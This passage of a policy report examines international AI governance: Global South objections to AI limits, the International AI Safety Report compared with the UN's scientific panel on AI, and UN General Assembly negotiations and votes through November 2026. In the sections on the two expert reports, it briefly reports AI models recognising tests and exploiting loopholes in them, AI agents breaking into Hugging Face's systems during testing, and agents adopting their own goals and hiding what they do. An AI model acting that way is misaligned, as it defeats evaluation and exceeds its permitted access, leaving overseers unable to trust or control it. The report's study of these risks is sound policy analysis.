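| Rule | Leader after four years | Follower after four years | Gap |
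|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| A cap of 120 for everyone | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| A cap of 60 for the follower only | 180 | 60 | 120 |

In the example, a common cap closes the gap, while a cap on the follower alone doubles it. The objection therefore applies to a treaty on the nuclear model but not to limits in general. However, the example leaves out the cost of compliance. If every developer had to pay for the same safety tests, a large American company would hardly notice the expense, while a small firm in Nairobi might give up. A common cap also doesn't help a country with no developers, and it would deny that country any benefits of models above the cap.

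The nuclear comparison is weakest on peaceful use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. The same plant can produce both, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level. General-purpose models have no similar dividing line, because the knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine can also help them design a pathogen. Safe access would therefore often mean using a model on its developer's servers, with safeguards, instead of holding a copy. Governments can cut off that access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

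BRICS leaders also limited their guidelines to non-military AI. They therefore claim a right to develop the technology but leave open how members may use it in war, which the nuclear treaty was meant to settle.

### What poorly defended states stand to lose

Supporters of limits answer the first two objections by arguing that states with weak defences have the most to lose from unsafe models, and that limits based on what a model can do would bind only a few developers.

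The African Union's strategy supports the first claim. It lists cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and disinformation among the dangers to the continent, and calls for stronger national cybersecurity. Malawi's minister said in Geneva that countries like his had to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". But a country that uses little AI also gives it fewer chances to go wrong. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Dialogue that 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. Low use protects a country from faults in systems it would otherwise have bought, but not from criminals abroad who target its banks, or from a pandemic. The claim therefore holds for misuse but is doubtful for malfunctions. It rests on reasoning about exposure rather than country-by-country measurements of losses.

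The second claim is true of legal duties. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, so a threshold near the frontier would bind almost nobody else, though its effects would spread further. South Centre and BRICS both want more open-source AI because it lets countries adapt models to local needs without depending on one supplier. A rule that prevents a company from publishing a dangerous model also takes a free model away from everyone who would have downloaded it. Namibia's minister recognised this conflict when she asked for open-source models that support innovation "without compromising safety".

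Developers in more countries will also cross any fixed threshold as the cost of reaching a given ability falls. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare them, but an ability that is dangerous when it costs a billion dollars is still dangerous when it costs a million. A threshold based on danger would therefore eventually bind newcomers too. This gives poorer governments good reason to negotiate now over the limits and what they would receive in return, even if the limits would not apply to their companies for years.

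Limits on frontier developers require almost no work from officials in Jakarta. Indonesia's slogan makes more sense for rules that would require a lot of it, such as a duty to certify every AI system in the country's hospitals.

### A seat without the means to use it

The third objection is the best documented. According to the African Union, most international meetings on AI take place in expensive cities in developed countries, and African governments often do not hear about them. Some discussions are too technical for the officials who do attend, and many African experts have moved abroad. India's minister of state for external affairs said at the Dialogue that "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South can take a meaningful part (The Tribune, *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*).

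In its April statement, the G77 asked for help with travel costs, information about interpretation and how delegations would register to speak, and no simultaneous sessions, since many of its delegations are small. It also asked for a longer, undivided session of government speeches so that every delegation could be heard. The speeches were instead split across two days, and the chair ended them on the second afternoon with an apology to the delegations still waiting, which could submit written statements instead. According to the Global Network Initiative's account of the meeting, Estonia's ambassador, one of the two co-chairs, acknowledged the criticism the next day and mentioned efforts to finance travel for those who could not afford it.

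Longer sessions would have had a drawback. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned in January against filling two days with scripted national statements. Such speeches leave little room to change anyone's mind. A government with three officials may still prefer them, because it can prepare a speech at home, whereas in an open discussion a larger delegation has a specialist for every subject.

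Advocates of inclusion reply that small states can pool their efforts. In a G77 statement, for example, one delegation already speaks for more than 130 governments. The African Union's strategy recommends training diplomats and holding workshops to agree on common positions before major meetings. Pooling saves staff, but it hides disagreements and favours requests that no member opposes. It also cannot give states the knowledge to question a safety test. Participants in the meeting that the Global Network Initiative described concluded that Western countries dominate AI safety institutes, while most other countries lack the skills and resources to participate.

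However, waiting for capacity before agreeing on any rules would take too long, and some capacity is growing. The African Union counted six members with a stand-alone AI strategy in 2024. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries by July 2025, but they included draft policies. Writing a strategy also takes far less capacity than running a laboratory that can test a frontier model.

### Who sets the agenda

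Governments disagree most about whom to blame for the fourth problem, agenda capture. Okolo and Raji blame mainly Western states and large companies. They argue that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's principles gained influence without the involvement of most developing countries, and that companies such as Google, OpenAI and China's Baidu set standards in practice because others have to use what they build. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, singled out rich individuals at the 2025 BRICS summit, saying AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (reported by D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

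Campaign groups are more willing than governments to name China in their criticism. Two coalitions from developing countries blamed "a handful of US and Chinese" corporations in a joint statement that CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation, republished before the Dialogue. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes the coalitions' estimate that these corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. In May the G77 expressed concern about a "limited number of countries and corporations" without naming any, which suits the group because it speaks jointly with China.

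China may also be shaping what its partners ask for. The consultancy Trivium China titled a note *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025). The resemblance is weak evidence of this, because a leading role for the UN and a right to develop technology are also standard G77 demands. Brazil hosted the summit, and the statement included something that each BRICS member already wanted.

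Research can set other states' agendas even when its sponsor puts no pressure on them. When the African Union listed the security threats from generative AI, it cited a British government paper that divides them into digital, political and physical risks. It could have chosen another source, but few African institutions had produced a comparable one. In its strategy, the African Union calls for African-led research on the risks, which would address the fourth objection more directly than another seat at a foreign summit.

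A common reply is that hosts and chairs can rotate. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) observes that India emphasised the impact of AI and the distribution of its benefits when it hosted the AI summit in February 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. Rotation works because the objection is correct that hosts influence the agenda. Funding is harder to rotate. CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an alliance of companies and campaigners, asked the UN to create dedicated funds for governments and civic groups in developing countries (CCG and GNI, 2026). The G77 also wants funding, but it has endorsed "voluntary" options, which would let donors decide what to pay for.

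### Different demands from the same bloc

Governments that share these objections want very different rules. India asked the scientific panel to avoid "policy prescription". Pakistan's minister told the Dialogue that inclusion means "a voice in writing the rules", and Mali's minister asked for an international framework with clear rules. Bahrain is leading exploratory work on a possible global treaty on AI risks. Thailand's minister considered fragmentation the greatest threat to public trust, while Indonesia's minister rejected uniform rules as unrealistic and unfair.

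According to Natorski, Russia, Iran and a few others reject multilateral cooperation on governing AI, and many other UN members are indifferent. Yet Russia and Iran belong to BRICS, whose leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance. The BRICS leaders' statement can satisfy both governments that want strong UN rules and those that want none, because it also places global governance under "national regulatory frameworks".

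Campaigners in developing countries often want firmer limits than their governments do. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called agreement on "red lines", or prohibited uses of AI, a critical outcome for the Dialogue. After the meeting, five coalitions published a list of possible red lines in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The list includes mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring, and AI that meaningfully adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The G77's July statement did not ask for any prohibitions. Some of the proposed bans would restrict governments' own police and armies, which may explain part of the difference.

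The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle every state has duties, but those that contributed more to a problem or have more resources must do more. Chad's minister similarly called for cooperation that takes account of each nation's means. The principle's effect on AI governance would depend largely on how negotiators divided the states. If they used the traditional list of developing countries, China would have lighter duties despite being the second-largest developer of advanced models. Dividing states by model capability would instead group China with the United States and leave nearly all of the G77 with few duties for now.

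### Evidence of influence

In July the Dialogue's co-chairs reported 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Their later summary raised the figures to more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Neither count measures how many officials each country could send. Signatures are also poor evidence of influence, as they were in the count of 118 states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites an index in which only six of 40 countries had signed all five of a set of safety declarations.

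No published study appears to have measured delegation sizes, speaking time or authorship at international AI meetings, but the UN's transcript allows a rough count of speakers for one session. Of the 27 speakers in the government segment on the second afternoon, 20 (74%) represented G77 countries, slightly more than the group's share of UN membership. Eleven of those 20 represented African countries. Developing countries had a fair share of the speaking slots that afternoon, although some delegations did not get to speak.

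Comparing the G77's requests with the outcome comes closer to measuring the group's influence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified.

| G77 request, April to July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Build capacity as well as widening access | The co-chairs called for "capacity, not access alone" |
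| Technology transfer on concessional terms | They mentioned "access to relevant technologies and resources", with no terms |
| Discussion of a Global Fund on AI | Several ministers supported a fund; the convergence areas mention investment but no fund |
| Attention to environmental costs | None of the four areas mentions them |
| Stronger accountability for companies | None of the four areas includes it |

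The G77's account of the problem entered the text, but its requests that would place demands on rich states or companies became vaguer or disappeared. It is hard to credit the G77 alone for the inclusion of its account, because the South Centre, the Maldives and others made the same point about capacity. In the four areas, the co-chairs also only describe what they observed, without committing anyone to act.

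Non-governmental groups had even less evidence that anyone had used their contributions. More than half of the written suggestions submitted before the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of contributor. Aneja and Gupta found it unclear how the organisers would use them. They also described the United States as absent or peripheral, although the transcript includes a speech by an American representative, who argued for voluntary cooperation with industry. The five coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start but said it included too few women and Indigenous people and little direct exchange with governments. They asked the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas and to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of any change to their panel. At the meeting on 8 July, participants called some of the consultations "more monologue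 than dialogue", and several organisations said they had had no chance to engage at all.

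## Assessing the science: two international expert reports

Two groups of scientists now assess advanced AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley, and 29 countries nominated advisers for its 2026 edition. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to all 193 member states. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Because the two groups do nearly the same work, comparing them gives some idea of the effect of wider membership.

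### Who writes the Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser to the report's 32-member panel.

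These advisers have little power over the text. They read a late draft and gave what Bengio and colleagues call "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to accept. As chair, Bengio makes the final decisions. No government approves the report, and it makes no policy recommendations.

The writers are much less international than the advisers. Of the 31 writers who list an institution, only one, from the Beijing group Concordia AI, appears to work for an organisation outside Europe and North America. Companies also comment on drafts. Eighteen did so for the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

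The United States is not among the nominating countries. Its Department of Commerce appeared in the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition and then declined to back it. They gave no public reason.

The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, concluded that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still miscounted objects in pictures. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were in a test or exploited loopholes in it, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

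Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up sharply before 2030, which makes the choice harder.

### How the UN chose 40 scientists

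The UN panel's members write its reports themselves, so the choice of members matters more than the choice of advisers does for the Safety Report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, sets the selection rules. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and recommend a single list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to give "due consideration" to government nominees but could choose others. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

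Several UN bodies, including ITU, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, until February 2029. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

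The resolution asks for geographical balance without setting regional quotas. Sorting the members of both groups into the UN's five regional groups shows how geographically balanced the selection was.

| UN regional group | UN member states | Countries advising the Safety Report | Members of the UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 (28%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 (28%) | 9 (31%) | 10 (25%) |
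| Eastern Europe | 23 (12%) | 1 (3%) | 3 (8%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 (17%) | 3 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 (15%) | 13 (45%) | 15 (38%) |

Africa's share is twice as high on the UN panel, while Latin America's is the same. Western countries are still heavily overrepresented relative to their share of UN membership, with about one panel member for every two states, compared with one for every seven in Africa. Measuring balance by population or by number of AI researchers would give different results, and the resolution does not specify which kind of balance is meant.

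Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* objects that more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. The UN lists 17 members as nationals of G77 countries and two as nationals of China, so the claim can be true only if at least six of these 19 are also citizens of a northern country. The UN lists only one country for each member, so its list cannot settle the claim, and a scientist who left Senegal or Egypt long ago counts towards the balance between North and South as much as one who stayed.

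The panel may only assess existing research. It must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter thematic briefs. Military AI is outside its mandate. The panel concluded that this exclusion also covers the military side of chemical and biological misuse, so it cannot assess a government's own weapons programme. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology in the session that starts in September 2027.

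### The appointment vote

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. At the same meeting the Assembly filled two seats on another UN body without voting, but the United States had asked for a recorded vote on the panel.

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record of the meeting. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate, and its mandate does not let it prescribe policy. Her objection makes more sense as a warning about the rules that governments might later base on the panel's findings.

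Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who, according to Ukraine's delegate, had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject just one name. The record contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Governments that voted in favour wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

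The American vote did not remove the two American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and the retired linguist Martha Palmer. The United States government has refused to support either assessment, although American scientists help write both.

### Catastrophic risk, safeguards and unequal capacity

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and did not require each member to endorse every point. The UN (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

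The two reports largely agree on catastrophic risk. The United Nations panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It knows of no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues similarly regard some risks from the most advanced AI as uncertain but potentially severe. The Safety Report goes into much more detail, with about 22 pages on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The panel covers security and environmental effects together in three pages and returns briefly to loss of control in a passage on agents. The panel also admits that scientists poorly understand how much AI raises the danger of an engineered pandemic.

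This agreement is weak evidence that either report is right, because the panel relied on the 2026 Safety Report. It cites that report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two groups also overlapped: besides Bengio, panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

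The agreement does have political significance, because a panel with nearly half its members from G77 countries and China kept the warning in its first report, even though some governments suspect that extreme risk is a rich country's concern. The panel followed the report in September with a thematic brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

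*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's press release for the brief, quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had now occurred together outside the laboratory: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

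Both groups consider present safeguards inadequate. The Safety Report devotes some 50 pages to managing risk, including technical safeguards, open-weight models and ways to make society more resilient. It favours several layers of protection, such as testing before release and tracking incidents afterwards, so that one measure can catch what another misses. The UN panel says less about how safeguards work and more about who can check them. Companies set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but little evidence about which work.

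The panel also comes close to the limit of its mandate when it calls a platform at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Even if the idea is good, the panel is a UN body and so not a neutral judge of it. Governments that already suspect the UN of overreach will notice this lack of neutrality.

The reports differ most on unequal capacity. Bengio and colleagues record that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but their 2026 edition has no chapter on unequal capacity. The UN panel discusses the issue throughout and distinguishes access to AI from the ability to influence how companies develop it. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the experts to assess a frontier model.

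The panel also links inequality to safety. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local crimes, such as a scam that uses East African mobile payments. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A group made up only of rich countries has little reason to look for such errors.

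This may reflect the two groups' different instructions as well as the panel's wider membership. The Assembly told the panel to cover opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's work. Their 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so a report from the smaller group of countries can address broader harms if its writers choose to.

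Membership probably affected the choice of evidence. Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates, co-wrote a study of African languages that the panel cites, and Finland's Anna Korhonen co-wrote the panel's main source on how few languages AI serves well. Korhonen's case suggests that a member's field can matter as much as her country. The broader mandate probably produced most of the difference, and the wider membership seems to have added examples without weakening the warnings about catastrophe.

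### Duplication and legitimacy

Two assessments take up the time of the same few experts, and they could eventually contradict each other. Governments could then quote whichever suited them, a form of forum shopping. Having Bengio lead both makes a contradiction less likely, but it also leaves governments that distrust him without an independent second opinion.

The Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks and left the broader ones to others. This division of labour might have avoided duplication, but the panel then chose loss of control for its first brief. It had a good reason, since the Hugging Face incident happened months after the Safety Report came out and governments needed an explanation quickly. But the panel has less to add on this subject than on languages, developing economies or the effects of governance, where it found large gaps in the evidence.

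The UN adds a right to question the experts. The panel's co-chairs can appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year, where any member state can challenge them, and they present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. A government outside the 29 has no comparable access to the experts behind the Safety Report. The 117 votes are a weaker sign of legitimacy than they may seem, because governments approved the panel's members before it had written anything, and no government has to accept its findings.

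Legitimacy also depends on independence, where each group has a different weakness. One government commissioned the Safety Report and provides much of its secretariat. The UN panel, in its July report, thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and one private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give a hostile government an easy argument against the panel's independence, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's conclusions about developers are unflattering.

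Companies may have more direct influence through the panel members they employ. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These employees help write the UN's report, whereas companies can only comment on the Safety Report. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but not to leave their jobs. Excluding company scientists would deprive the panel of some of the few people who have seen how developers build these models.

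On balance, the second assessment seems worthwhile. Most countries had no part in nominating the Safety Report's advisers, and the panel has brought in evidence that the report's narrower 2026 edition left out. The case for a second assessment would be stronger if the panel openly borrowed the Safety Report's technical findings, as it largely does already, and spent its own effort on other questions.

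### Why the climate panel is a poor model

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both supporters and critics soon called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also assesses existing research for governments, but its member governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment. A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later, and neither AI report commits governments in this way.

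Developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the AI panel, including guidance on how it runs and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The dispute shows that including more states can conflict with protecting scientists from state influence. Negotiators settled the dispute by leaving the panel's rules of procedure out of the resolution, which explains why Britain was still asking for them on the day of the vote.

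Line-by-line approval would also be too slow. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports, and approval has become harder as climate politics has become more bitter. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, so systems could handle tasks a thousand times longer by the time governments approved a report.

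The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise: a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. Objections could then appear beside the scientists' conclusions without delaying or rewriting them. Under the IPCC's consensus method, the United States could have held up any sentence of a report whose authors it had voted against appointing.

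## Debating and voting at the United Nations

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, so a government that opposes a proposal can force a vote but cannot block the text alone. No government forced a vote on the Assembly's first four major texts on civilian AI, which passed by consensus between March 2024 and August 2025. In November 2026, however, one of the Assembly's committees split 79 to 57 on a Russian draft, with 47 abstentions.

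### How the Assembly makes a text

Any member state can propose a resolution. Its diplomats write a draft, discuss the wording with other delegations in informal meetings, and look for co-sponsors. The draft then goes to the full General Assembly or to one of its six main committees, which also include every member state. The First Committee deals with disarmament, and the Second Committee deals with economic and financial matters, including the use of AI for development.

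A committee can only recommend a draft, so the full Assembly must also decide on it, usually some weeks later and along with many others. In 2024 the Second Committee sent the Assembly 39 draft resolutions and two draft decisions at once, according to the United Nations. The committee's rapporteur said consensus had been harder to reach than in earlier sessions. The full Assembly seldom reverses a committee's decision because the same governments vote at both stages.

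If no delegation asks for a vote, the chair declares the text adopted. Diplomats call this consensus, even if some governments don't care about the text and others dislike it but don't want to oppose it alone. A government can also join the consensus and then read out a statement distancing itself from particular paragraphs. When there is a vote, a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough on most subjects, so abstentions don't count.

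Assembly resolutions are recommendations to states, which face no penalty for ignoring them. But the Assembly has authority over the UN itself, and can create bodies, appoint their members and approve their budgets. It could therefore set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI, though it could not make a developer answer the panel's questions. Recommendations sometimes lead to law later. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two binding treaties based on it took effect in 1976, but a similar delay would be too long for AI, which changes every few months.

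### Four texts without a vote

The General Assembly adopted the first text, a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, on 21 March 2024. It had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the British newspaper Morning Star. The Assembly called on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but left each government to judge which systems those were.

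China led the second resolution, on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. It included a call for a "non-discriminatory" business environment. China could read this as criticism of American controls on chip exports, while the United States could support it without lifting any of them. The two rivals were able to back each other's resolutions within four months largely because neither resolution required them to change anything.

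The Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology that also covers internet access and data, went further by committing governments to create the scientific panel and hold a global dialogue on AI. The Assembly adopted it at the Summit of the Future in September 2024 as part of a larger pact. Russia proposed a late amendment to the pact on interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Russia then distanced itself from the pact but did not ask for a vote on it. Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua sided with Russia in 2024 and co-sponsored its AI draft two years later.

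The Compact left the details of both new bodies to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led. These produced resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). According to the UN's press release, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on its main priorities, such as capacity-building. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus sent a strong signal that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

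At the same meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same with the AI resolution but let it pass. Six months later it demanded a vote on the panel's members and objected to the panel's creation. The consensus of August 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the American government supported the new bodies.

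### The first Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 scheduled two sessions of the Dialogue before or after existing UN events. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the annual AI for Good summit run by the ITU, a UN agency. Governments already sending officials to the summit could cover both events in one trip.

The 163 national delegations included more than 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital diplomacy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part alongside companies, campaigners and researchers. All 193 could have taken part, but about 30 did not attend.

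The two days combined government speeches, a session on the science, and discussions of four themes, with no negotiation of a text. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, asked governments and other participants to volunteer to lead the thematic discussions. According to the programme in the UN's transcript, the last working session, a 90-minute "Dialogue of Dialogues", brought ministers and other participants together to compare what they had heard.

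The co-chairs instead published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Because it is their own account, it did not need any government's approval and does not commit any government to its contents.

The UN Innovation Network reproduces their four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, which largely follow the G77's account of the problem, are that AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access, and that unequal computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation. The third is that governments and developers must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

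Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes, but none of the four areas of convergence is about the safety of advanced models. The co-chairs found no shared position on which abilities are too dangerous to release, who should test for them, or what a developer must report after an accident. The fourth area includes a call for more cooperation "to identify areas of possible convergence". Funding also remained unresolved.

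The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out child protection as a recurring theme. No government wants to argue against it, and officials do not need to understand how a frontier model works to know that a chatbot should not encourage a child to harm herself. A practical agreement on child safety would be some evidence that a universal forum can get past general statements. It would be weaker evidence that the forum can do so on loss of control, where governments disagree about how serious the danger is.

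The Dialogue's second session is due to be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations, the President of the General Assembly appointed the session's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October 2026. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they are expected to lead governments towards common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings could influence whether the Assembly keeps, changes or drops the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027.

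Moving the Dialogue to New York will help some small states, since nearly every member has a permanent mission there and could send a diplomat already posted in the city. Specialists from the capital would still need plane tickets and American visas. In its report on the Assembly's annual debate of leaders, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of abusing its position as host. American visa restrictions had kept the Palestinian president from travelling to New York for a second year. Nothing suggests that the United States plans to keep anyone away from the Dialogue, but for this session it will control participants' entry to the host country.

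### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia proposed a resolution in the Second Committee that would have governments assess the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm their support for both. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft had 13 paragraphs and left out military uses. As in earlier texts, the Assembly would affirm that states must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

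The more contentious parts concerned the UN's authority and the needs of developing countries. In *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ lists technology transfers, protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger "digital sovereignty" (a state's control over its own data and digital systems), and a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI. Most of these demands also appear in G77 statements.

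During the negotiations, other delegations accused Russia of starting a parallel process, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages. The changes did not produce a consensus, and the committee voted in late November.

The vote was 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release about 13 resolutions that the committee had approved. The two Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. 47 is more likely, because it brings the total to 183 states, the number that also voted on a text about sand and dust storms reported in the same release.

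The governments that explained their votes gave quite different reasons:

| Speaker | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others |
| Ireland, for the European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks there |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
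| Mexico | For | Supported the draft, but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue |

Cuba's delegate argued that developing countries needed a real part in creating, using and governing AI. Britain considered the vote itself proof that the text lacked consensus, which is true but doesn't explain what was wrong with the text. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

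The American complaint probably concerns open-source technology, judging by РАПСИ's report on the negotiations. The EU's "separate process" may be the coming review of the Compact. If so, the procedural objection has some merit. The Assembly had already asked two co-chairs to look for common understandings by May 2027, and a Russian-led resolution six months earlier could have settled some of the wording before they began. Mexico shared part of this concern but voted yes.

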